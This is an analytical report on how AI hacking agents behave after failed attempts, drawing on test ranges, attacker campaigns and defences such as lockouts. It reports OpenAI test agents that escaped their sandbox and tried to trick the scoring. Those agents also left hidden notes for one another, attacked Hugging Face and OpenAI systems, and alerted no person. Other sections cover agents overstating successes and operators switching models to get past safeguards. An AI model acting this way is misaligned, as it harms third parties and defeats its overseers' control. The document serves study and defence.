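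So an attacker who keeps failing may gain more from waiting for a better model than from another thousand attempts with the old one. The wait may be short even for an attacker who wants an open-weight model, which no provider can switch off. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open-weight model with an Anthropic model from June. The two performed similarly on three new ranges with stronger security, though neither finished AISI's hardest range.

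AISI switched off the GPT models' safeguards against hacking, so the Zero Energy result shows what the models can do without them. An ordinary customer using the public version would still face those safeguards, but people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

### Nobody was trying to stop the agents

None of these tests included a person or program that detected the agent and tried to stop it. Wei and colleagues' puzzles couldn't react, and Erdem kept the target machine unchanged. Luo and colleagues turned on the operating system's standard protections, but noted that decoys and active defences would affect success rates on real networks.

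AISI said in April that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy was better secured, but Thesis9 reports that it also had no security team watching, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

When a test has no defender, the chance of a block is zero, which is the condition that most favours persistence. Failures within an attempt also have almost no consequences. An agent can fail fifty times at one point of entry and use what it has learned on the next. On a monitored network, the third try might have led someone to investigate.

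The Zero Energy run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which could give a defender time to interrupt it. If a security team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing the agent and disconnecting it, a run of that length would finish undisturbed 57% of the time. If the hourly chance were 50%, it would finish less than 3% of the time. The hourly chances are invented, and this was the model's fastest run, so its other runs would have been exposed for longer.

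This calculation assumes that the agent would be as easy to notice as it was in the test, where it lost nothing by setting off alarms and so had no reason to avoid them. A capable model might hide well if its success depended on it, perhaps by working more slowly or skipping the riskier steps. The range results therefore overstate how often the same run would succeed against a defender, and are very weak evidence of how well the agent could adapt to one.

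An undefended test range may be fairly realistic for some organisations. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. A small firm may have nobody reading its security alerts at night, and a five-hour run would fit overnight.

The models can also find flaws that testers did not plant. During a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to search a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems in how it was set up. Because AISI was cooperating in a search of its own platform, the exercise did not test whether the models could break in unnoticed.

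In April AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders. It warned that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. Zero Energy has stronger controls than the earlier ranges, but GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes leave no room for a better model to score higher. Testers will need a network that responds to agents' actions to learn whether agents can recover from failures that have consequences.

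## What have attackers' AI agents done in practice when an attempt failed?

In real attacks, AI agents that failed to get into a system have usually looked for an easier one. Only a few public records show in detail what an agent did after it failed, because most reports focus on what the attacker stole or which tools it used.

The most detailed record comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. On July 30, 2026, it published a reconstruction of a hacking campaign by a Chinese-speaking operator, based on the operator's files. The operator sent orders to an AI agent through Telegram. While carrying out one of them, the agent started a file server that exposed the operator's entire workspace to the internet, including target lists, exploit scripts and a log of the agent's work.

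### Two products and no way in

The log covers one session on May 7, 2026, in which the agent used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unit 42 recovered no instructions after the first. The operator may have sent more, but the agent's recorded reasoning is enough to explain why it changed course.

The agent started with a publicly known vulnerability in a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 copies of the tool online, scanned them and identified one as vulnerable. The attack on that system failed because an intruder could use the flaw only if the owner had set up the tool in one of two ways, and this owner had done neither. The agent worked out the reason, estimated the number of systems it could get into this way as "probably 0" and stopped targeting the tool.

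It then compared ten families of software and chose an automation tool that was far more widespread. A search showed about 647,000 copies worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese systems and probed roughly 40. Most did not respond, but three ran outdated versions with known flaws, and the agent tried to get into those. The exploit would work only if a certain kind of page was open to the public. One of the three systems had pages of that kind, but they all required a login. The agent checked more than 50 other systems for an open page and found none. The log ends there, so it is unclear whether the agent gave up, ran out of money or carried on.

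Zhao and colleagues found that agents often misread their failures on ordinary tasks. This agent seems to have diagnosed both of its failures correctly, but the diagnosis didn't help it against the systems it had just attacked. Repeating an exploit doesn't open a page that the owner has closed, so the agent could only use the information to look for a system with different settings.

Unit 42 concludes that "the margin of failure was narrow", because the agent would have broken into targets with weaker default settings. A single setting did make the difference on each system, but the agent found no system in its sample with the weaker setting, which suggests that the protective setting was common.

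The sample was also small, at 100 of the 25,209 systems. If one in a thousand systems were open, about 25 would have let the agent in, but a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time. An agent that kept sampling would probably have found one. If each batch of 100 took ten minutes, the whole list would take about 42 hours.

Unit 42 thinks the agent kept its sample small to save computing power. If so, retrying across the whole list would have taken too much computing power, even though each probe used very little. The log is therefore some evidence for the worry that persistence works, but only for an attacker willing to accept any of 25,000 victims. It isn't evidence that the agent would eventually have got into the first system it attacked.

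### What the operator did by hand

The same operator had much more success breaking into systems without the agent. Unit 42 confirmed that the operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers used for data analysis. The operator also attacked at least twelve other systems by hand, but Unit 42 could not confirm that any of those attacks succeeded. Together, the operator and the agent tried to get into more than 460 targets. The total may be higher, because the operator had deleted a file listing the targets of another round of attacks.

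The only sustained effort against a single target in these files closely resembled what people fear from a learning attacker, but it was also manual. A human operator attacked a government body in Malaysia over several days, refined the attack, and later returned through a service that hid where the traffic came from.

The operator used different flaws by hand, against different targets, and the agent's session may have been short, so this case doesn't show that people are better at this than agents. Unit 42 estimates that the agent took minutes to choose and check targets, work that would have taken a person hundreds of hours.

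The agent could also have improved later, because the operator had built a system for saving procedures that worked and reusing them in other sessions. The operator had already given the agent three sets of instructions for hacking tasks. But the agent never got in during this session, so there was little to save from it.

The operator had tried Western models too. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that, after further attempts, it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Disabling the account did not end the campaign, and Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek's model, which had fewer.

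### An attack with nobody directing it

In September 2026, Google's security researchers said they had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The November edition of their regular report on how attackers use AI, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), describes such a system.

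Google's analysts believe that AI ran an entire cyberattack without human involvement, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left open to the internet. The server held a system of several AI agents, which Google calls exploit_agent. It watched for new patches to widely used web software, worked out which flaw each patch removed, wrote an exploit and ran it against systems that might not have installed the patch yet. The server also contained data stolen from victims, mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state.

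The stolen data suggests that the attackers had moved beyond testing. However, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comment in the configuration file called the system a "pilot". The server also contained ordinary scripts for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites, and some of the data may have come from those scripts. Google also describes the automation more narrowly than "from beginning to end", saying that the attackers automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a person. People still had to build the system and pay for the models, and they probably chose the French websites.

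A system like this doesn't depend on any one target or flaw. If one exploit fails, it can try to build another from the next patch, and it can use an exploit that works against every site whose owner is slow to update. Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days, since a patch narrows down where to look. The owner's best protection is to install the patch before the exploit arrives, so this method directly tests the premise that the target doesn't change faster than the attacker learns.

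Owners of vulnerable systems may have little time to respond. Riley describes a campaign against print-management software that began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. The attackers probably used AI to write their exploits, and in one case they took control of the victim's network within minutes of first getting in.

After software makers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. An author loses almost nothing by publishing a broken exploit, and an attacker who can test each one privately may need only one that works.

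Google also counted the zero-days that attackers used, which averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then rose to 22 in August. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. The rise fits that conclusion, but August is a single month, and the count covers all attackers, whether or not they used AI. The count is also weak evidence about exploit_agent, which worked from flaws that already had patches.

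Google says that attackers' AI tools currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Such a tool makes more attempts per hour, but each is more likely to be blocked. This approach is poorly suited to a single well-monitored network, where one alarm may end the attack, and makes more sense against thousands of sites, most of which nobody monitors. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as the models improve, which would make longer attacks on one target more practical.

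### Agents that misjudged their own success

An agent can also fail without recognising it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-backed group had used its Claude model for espionage. The trade outlet MSSP Alert reports in *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* that the group tried to break into about 30 companies and succeeded in a few cases. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six critical points in each attempt.

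Anthropic also reported that the model overstated its successes. This weakens Wei and colleagues' argument that an intruder knows immediately when it has succeeded, because an agent may not be able to tell restricted data from worthless data.

Even a low rate of false reports can cause trouble when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts succeed, and the agent also reports success after 5% of its failures. In 10,000 attempts it would report 100 real successes and 495 false ones, so only about 17% of its reported successes would be real. If it stopped at the first reported success, it would probably stop too soon, and if it saved every procedure it reported as successful, most of them wouldn't work. The attacker can prevent this by having a person check the results, but then the attack no longer runs by itself.

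The security company Check Point found a similar problem in attacks that used ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing. Organisations use such programs to find weaknesses in their own systems by attacking them. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted the program. Ten had exposed their full databases, which let the researchers read the operators' instructions and the agents' work.

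*How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) describes one campaign from these databases. An operator who wanted to steal cryptocurrency gave the agents 292 objectives and mostly left them alone. They exchanged 400,791 messages, or about 1,370 per objective, and produced 230 findings without further prompting. The campaign earned nothing. In some cases the agents treated a normal reply from a cryptocurrency service's software as proof of a theft, but a service can accept a request without moving any money.

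The agents in Check Point's material broke into some systems. They reached databases, obtained login details for cloud services, and in one case carried out an attack through a software supplier. So they had more trouble turning access into money than gaining it. That may not matter to an attacker who only wants to get in, but it weakens the assumption that attempts are cheap for one who has to pay for 400,000 messages.

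### Working around an obstacle

In some cases the agent or its operator worked around an obstacle. Gibson reports that one ARTEX operator's agents ran into the safeguards of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. As in Unit 42's case, the attack continued after a person changed the supplier.

Agents have also got around obstacles by themselves. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) cites an analysis of 184 copies of the program by the security company ReversingLabs. When a defender blocked the internet address an attack came from, the agents replaced it within minutes. This is evidence that agents don't simply leave when a target resists. Blocking an address only delayed the attempts briefly, so it wasn't a block in the sense used here.

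Google's September report, as summarised by CyberInsider, describes another case. A financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run agents that searched for other people's login details. The attacker built and launched the operation in under six hours. The agents corrected errors and changed addresses without constant supervision, and collected thousands of login details. However, correcting an error in a scan is much easier than getting past a working defence, and the agents had a huge number of places to search.

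An earlier case comes closer to an agent that learns about a particular target. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent used a memory system to keep an up-to-date record of what it knew about the target, and it switched between tools based on its own reasoning. An attacker who wanted to keep attacking one organisation for weeks would need something like this. Google treats the case as a sign that attackers are moving towards systems that need little human oversight.

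Some failures happen during testing, where victims can't see them. According to the same report, attackers have tried out AI agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable before using them. APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. In another case, criminals had prepared a zero-day exploit to use against many victims at once. Google believes they developed it with AI. Google found the exploit and worked with the software's maker, and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

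An exploit that works on its first use against a victim may have failed hundreds of times beforehand. The victim's records would show only the quick success, not the learning that led to it.

### The search for easier targets

Most of the agents searched widely for targets. Gibson describes the campaigns in Check Point's databases as mainly opportunistic and financially motivated, with targets ranging from cryptocurrency services to gambling sites. The security company TrendAI found the same in three attacks on organisations in Japan, described in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In the most automated attack, 44 agents divided the work, checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses in a short period in October 2026, and wrote a report on each in the same format.

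In the other two, people led the attacks and used AI for planning or for writing tools. One of them ran for 24 days and included the theft of land records, login details and email data from a mapping server whose owner had never changed the default password. TrendAI argues that AI has given attackers more workers but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

Some attackers limit their targets by country or industry. *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), a post by the Japanese security company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, traced one set of ARTEX attacks to a server that had targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same industry. The company then found six more AI-driven attack servers aimed at Japan, each concentrating on a few industries. An organisation can therefore be targeted because of its country or its business, but the attacker still has other targets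 if that attempt fails.

An attacker who will accept any victim usually does better by moving on after a failure. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success on a hardened system and a 5% chance on a neglected one. If attempts are independent, twenty attempts on the hardened system have about a 2% chance of at least one success, while one attempt on each of twenty neglected systems has about a 64% chance, and each owner sees only one attempt. Staying with the hardened system would be better only if learning raised the chance of success there far above 0.1%.

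Almost all of this evidence comes from attackers who made mistakes. Unit 42, Google, Check Point and TrendAI could each study an attack because somebody had left a server open. Check Point could read ten databases, 0.4% of the systems it identified. There are far more attack servers than anyone has examined closely. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that investigators found about 1,000 from October onwards, and The Hacker News reports 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels between June and late November. The second figure includes duplicates and many panels that belong to security researchers.

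The record probably understates how often agents persist, because attackers who carelessly expose their logs may also be impatient. A careful group that used an agent slowly against one ministry would leave fewer traces and be less likely to expose its logs. There may also be an opposite bias, since security companies sell protection against these attacks and have little reason to write about an agent that failed on its first day.

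Spies have less freedom than thieves to choose easy victims. The espionage group that used Claude had a list of about 30 targets, and the operator in Unit 42's case spent days on one government body, but people made important decisions in both cases. The clearest public example of agents persisting without such direction is the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents.

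## What happened when OpenAI's test agents did not give up?

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had picked the company as a target or told the agents to attack anything outside the test. The agents were trying to pass, and many had tasks that were probably impossible.

The count of 700 comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the incident. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact their report.

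### Tasks with no solution

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software and one of its vulnerabilities, which the agent has to use to obtain a flag. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that presents the test, reports that the best model solved 157 tasks within two hours, with standard defences switched off.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the incident, the company's models had between them found a correct answer to 700 of the 898 tasks. None had solved the other 198. Some of those may just have been very hard, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended vulnerability. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, which is more than 198, perhaps because a model can sometimes obtain the flag in another way.

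Many of the OpenAI agents given impossible tasks worked out that they could not succeed. The agent in Unit 42's log moved on to other software when it reached a similar conclusion, but each of OpenAI's agents had only one task. OpenAI found that they rarely gave up, even when the task appeared impossible, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort. Some escaped the test environment, reached the internet and then attacked other organisations' systems.

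The agents had found a way to leave notes for one another. Based on these notes, the unsolved tasks appear to have been a main cause of the incident. During it, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved, which made up only 22% of the test. If the 93% counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that a model had solved before.

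OpenAI also gave some agents far more computation than its public products allow, and some ran for days, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI treats the extra computation as a second cause of the agents' persistence, but it is hard to separate from the first. An agent that solves its task stops, so those still running after several days will mostly be ones that can't solve theirs.

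The agents may have persisted partly because training before the test had reinforced finding ways around obstacles. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken. Some received a reward after using methods that OpenAI had not intended, which can make agents more likely to use such methods again.

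### A success the agents did not recognise

Within hours of finding one another's notes, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the intended vulnerability. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained the flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected such a check, so they tried to learn how the scoring worked and how to trick it. Many agents continued for days, even though this couldn't improve their score.

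The agents in Check Point's material mistook ordinary replies for successful thefts. OpenAI's agents made the opposite mistake and failed to recognize when they had succeeded. This was arguably more dangerous here, because it gave them a reason to continue after they had what they needed.

The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think that most agents were looking for information about the scoring system. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' work, so most showed an interest in both. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified these agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model,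 and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased research model.

### How one agent's failure helped another

About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. One agent with little of its computing budget left gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. When the newer agent read that the first had already checked one possibility, it decided not to check it again. Each agent made its own attempt, but later attempts drew on earlier failures, so together the agents fit the definition of a learning attacker.

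Sharing notes also let the agents learn from failures that a lone agent could not have learned from. One agent volunteered for an experiment that could crash its own environment, and never reported back. The others waited, concluded that the experiment had ended that agent's run, and warned everyone not to repeat it. Agents with little budget left took similar risks to gather information for the rest, sometimes after others pressed them to do so.

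Wrong explanations spread in the same way. When some agents' environments restarted unexpectedly, others blamed a shortage of memory, until agents with plenty of memory reported restarts too. Another agent announced a pattern in the restarts and predicted the next one, but the others soon found the prediction was wrong. Zhao and colleagues found many mistaken explanations in the notes of agents working alone. A group can make as many mistakes as a lone agent, but its members have more chances to notice them.

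Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. They base this judgment on the records, not on a comparison with isolated agents that had the same total computation.

### What each block stopped

OpenAI had at least two chances to intervene before July. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the shared notes and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, according to Axios, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

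The agents first faced a real block after their own heavy activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services on July 4. The company opened a security investigation the next day, closed one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the shared notes, although the people leading the response did not yet understand what the notes were for.

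OpenAI approved a restart on July 7. About 20 hours after the first of the new runs began, agents were leaving one another notes again, and by the end of July 8 they had regained access to the internet. Losing their earlier notes had delayed them very little. The repair had removed one route out, but the new runs used the same test with the same impossible tasks, so the agents had the same reasons to look for another.

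The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday, July 11. Over the weekend they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. Around 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents, including the ones coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the interruption was probably luck.

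AI-assisted monitoring helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion, and the company locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Some found that they had lost access and decided to wait for it to return. Another told the rest that the route no longer worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and found no tampering with the models it offers to the public.

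This ended the agents' access to Hugging Face, but the company could not switch the agents off because they ran on somebody else's machines. On July 16, Hugging Face still did not know whose machines they were. From July 13 to July 19, agents tried to get further into OpenAI's own networks, and eventually gained full administrator access to a group of research machines. They could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

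Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, one of OpenAI's security alerts flagged unusual activity, and the company began stopping the test runs. This alert came eight days after the first entry into Hugging Face and 22 days after the June alert. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

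Closing a route or locking the agents out of one company ended only the attempts that depended on that access, and the agents continued elsewhere. The July 19 block was different because OpenAI controlled the machines and could stop the agents' runs.

### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no person directed. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thinks the agent cheated but did not go rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

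Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, agreed that the model had not developed malicious goals. But he told Stokel-Walker that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

Both men spoke in July, and the reports published in August support part of what each said. The agents were trying to pass the test, as Woodward said. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, says in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents knowingly ignored the test's limits. The instructions told them to use only the specified vulnerability, and they often acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

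A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents using the shared notes during the attack joined in, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a person.

OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. This suggests that the test set-up mattered a great deal, so the incident may be weaker evidence about persistence in general. But the reduction is less reassuring when there are 700 attackers, because a hundredth of them is still seven, and one agent that finds a way in can tell all the others.

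OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* summarises the lesson as "AI should be allowed to give up". This training could make OpenAI's agents less likely to repeat the episode, but a criminal who wants a persistent agent has no reason to train it to stop.

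### Similar admissions, lawsuits and the European inquiry

Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases in the weeks after the attack. Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. These cases show that other companies also failed to contain their models, but they are weaker evidence about persistence, because a model can leave a badly configured test even when its task is possible.

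Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16. The complaint accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. It asks the court to order the company to stop the harm, give up profits and pay $2,500 per violation.

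OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem facing "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Stanciuc writes that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI says it found out through its own alert and investigation. Both could be partly true if OpenAI first heard of an attack through Hugging Face's disclosure and only later discovered that its own agents were responsible.

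A public-interest law nonprofit had already sued OpenAI in California in late September (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The nonprofit wants the court to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, and in early December it was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales under the EU's AI Act. But the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some legal experts doubt that the Act applies here. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents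 could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission is also looking into an earlier incident, from May, in which thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

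## How far do rate limits and lockouts hold it back?

OpenAI's test agents could keep trying for days because the company had given them plenty of computing power. More computing power doesn't help at a login page that locks after ten wrong passwords. So a program can retry freely only where the system doesn't count attempts. Limits on guessing protect a single account very well, but they don't apply to much of what a learning attacker does.

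### How the limits work

A rate limit caps how many requests or attempts a system accepts in a given time, such as ten logins a minute from one internet address. A program that reaches the cap has to wait, but can then continue. A growing delay lengthens the wait after each failed guess. An account lockout is stricter because, after a set number of failures, the account accepts no logins, even with the right password, until some time has passed or someone unlocks it.

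The current US standard, SP 800-63B in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), allows at most 100 consecutive failed logins on one account with the same authenticator (a password, code-generating app or other way of proving who you are). The service must then disable that authenticator, and the owner has to register it again. Services may set a lower limit, and may add waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour with repeated failures. If the wait doubled after every failure until it reached an hour, a program that could otherwise make 100 guesses in one second would need nearly four days.

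### One chance in 10,000

Many services ask for a six-digit code as well as a password. There are a million possible codes, so 100 guesses at a random one have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A wrong guess rules out one code and gives no information about the rest, so the most capable AI model does no better than a script that counts up from zero. NIST also requires time-based codes to change at least every two minutes, after which earlier wrong guesses no longer rule anything out.

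The chance rises to about 3 in 10,000 if the service also accepts the codes just before and after the current one, in case a clock is slow. NIST advises services to restart the count of failed attempts when the owner logs in successfully, so the limit does not cap the total number of guesses over the account's lifetime.

Temporary lockouts also let a patient attacker come back, but they can make guessing too slow to be practical. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a paper on password security, cites a finding that a random six-digit PIN is well protected if the account locks for 24 hours after three failures. That allows 1,095 guesses a year. If the PIN never changes, the attacker has about a 0.11% chance of finding it in a year and would need more than 450 years to reach even odds.

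All this assumes that the service has a limit, and some don't. *Domijn* (2026) tested domain registrars, which register website addresses for customers, and found only two that limited guesses at one-time codes on each account. Some others counted failures per internet address, which is less effective against an attacker with many of them. In the paper's example, an attacker makes about 100 guesses a second at a service that accepts three codes at any moment. With no limit, an hour of this would succeed about 66% of the time. *AdaptAuth* also cites an older survey in which 126 of 150 websites still allowed a login after 100 failures.

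### Passwords are easier to guess than random codes

Passwords are much easier to guess than random codes because many people choose the same ones. *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026) cites an estimate that trying the ten most popular passwords on each account would open about 1% of accounts. Ten guesses at a random six-digit code would succeed only 0.001% of the time.

This advantage comes from knowledge the attacker had before the first guess, typically from lists of leaked passwords. Failed logins add little to that knowledge. A lockout therefore can't remove the advantage, but it limits the attacker to the first few entries on the list. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* tells services to refuse such common passwords when people try to set them. The list of refused passwords should be long enough to cover what an attacker is likely to try before reaching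 the limit.

Limits also don't stop an attacker who already knows the password. *The 23andMe Data Breach* (2025) cites an experiment on decoy servers in which rate limiting cut login attempts by 99.2%, but that doesn't mean successful intrusions fell by as much. In the breach at 23andMe, a DNA-testing company, the attackers used passwords that had leaked from other sites. If a customer has reused a leaked password, the first try can work, leaving no failed logins to count.

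### When the attacker has the password file

Well-run sites store only a scrambled form of each password, called a hash. In offline guessing, an attacker steals the file of hashes, scrambles guesses on their own machines, and looks for a match. The stolen file is a non-stateful target, so it never locks, and the site has no record of the failed guesses.

*An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* (Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, 2014) estimates that a password is probably safe from guessing at the login page if it can survive a million guesses, and from offline guessing if it can survive 100 trillion, which is 100 million times as many. Making a password between those two figures slightly stronger achieves nothing, because it is already strong enough for the login page and would still be too weak against offline guessing.

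*Pushing on String*, a later article by the same researchers, shows where the larger number comes from. An attacker with 1,000 graphics chips, each making 10 billion guesses a second, could make about 100 trillion guesses at each of a million accounts in four months. Faster hardware raises that number, but the number of guesses an attacker can make at the login page depends mainly on what the site permits.

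Sites can slow offline guessing by choosing a scrambling method that takes more computation. If each guess takes a hundredth of a second, the same 1,000 chips can still make about 10 billion guesses at each of 100 accounts in four months. That is a large improvement, but the attacker still gets 100 million times as many guesses as the NIST limit allows at a login page.

Stricter password rules help less than one might expect. The article cites a study of Carnegie Mellon University, which required at least eight characters and a mix of character types, yet 48% of the passwords were guessed within 100 trillion attempts. The researchers suggest that an attacker who controls 10% of the accounts in a company network, or probably far fewer, already has nearly everything worth having. They see more promise in making every password check depend on a secret key kept inside special hardware. A stolen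 password file is then useless by itself, and each guess has to go through the defender's equipment, which can again limit the number of attempts.

### Attempts that a limit never counts

Rate limits and lockouts only count requests that reach the defender, so they don't count offline guesses or the failures of an attacker who practises on a private copy of the victim's software.

Microsoft (2026) reports that the AI-run intrusions it has seen consistently began at internet-facing services running software with known vulnerabilities. An intruder who gets in that way may never enter a password, so a lockout may never trigger. Login limits still apply to a very common kind of attack. Password attacks made up more than 97% of attacks on people's accounts and identities, according to Microsoft's 2025 figure in The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*.

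An attacker can also stay under the limit by making one attempt on each of many targets. Suppose one system in a hundred is open because its owner never changed a weak default setting. An attacker who tries 460 systems once each, about as many as in the campaign that Unit 42 reconstructed, finds at least one open system with probability:

1 − 0.99^460 ≈ 99%

Even the strictest possible limit, one attempt per target, leaves the chance of success at 99%, because each owner already sees at most one attempt. If owners or software makers close nine in ten of the open systems, so that only one system in a thousand is still open, the chance falls to 37%. If only one in ten thousand is open, it is under 5%.

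Limits per account therefore protect individual accounts, but protecting the whole population requires replacing weak default settings with safe ones. Safe defaults stopped the agent in Unit 42's log. An attacker can respond by trying more systems. If one system in a thousand is still open, 4,600 attempts bring the chance of getting into at least one back to 99%. This works until no open systems are left. A software maker can get much closer to that point than individual owners can, because a safe default applies to every new copy of the product.

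Password attackers already spread their guesses in this way. Microsoft (2025) describes "password spraying", in which an attacker tries a few passwords on each of many accounts, often from different internet addresses and over several days. Few of the guesses succeed, but repeated guesses at one account would soon lock it and expose the attacker. If ten guesses at each account open 1% of accounts, an attacker could expect to get into about 50 of the 5,000 accounts at a large company.

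A service can respond by counting failures across all its accounts. More than 50,000 networks carry login traffic to Microsoft each day, and 20 of them send over 80% of the password spraying. Blocking or slowing those networks would stop many guesses that look harmless individually, but attackers can move to other networks, and some of the blocked or slowed networks presumably carry legitimate customers.

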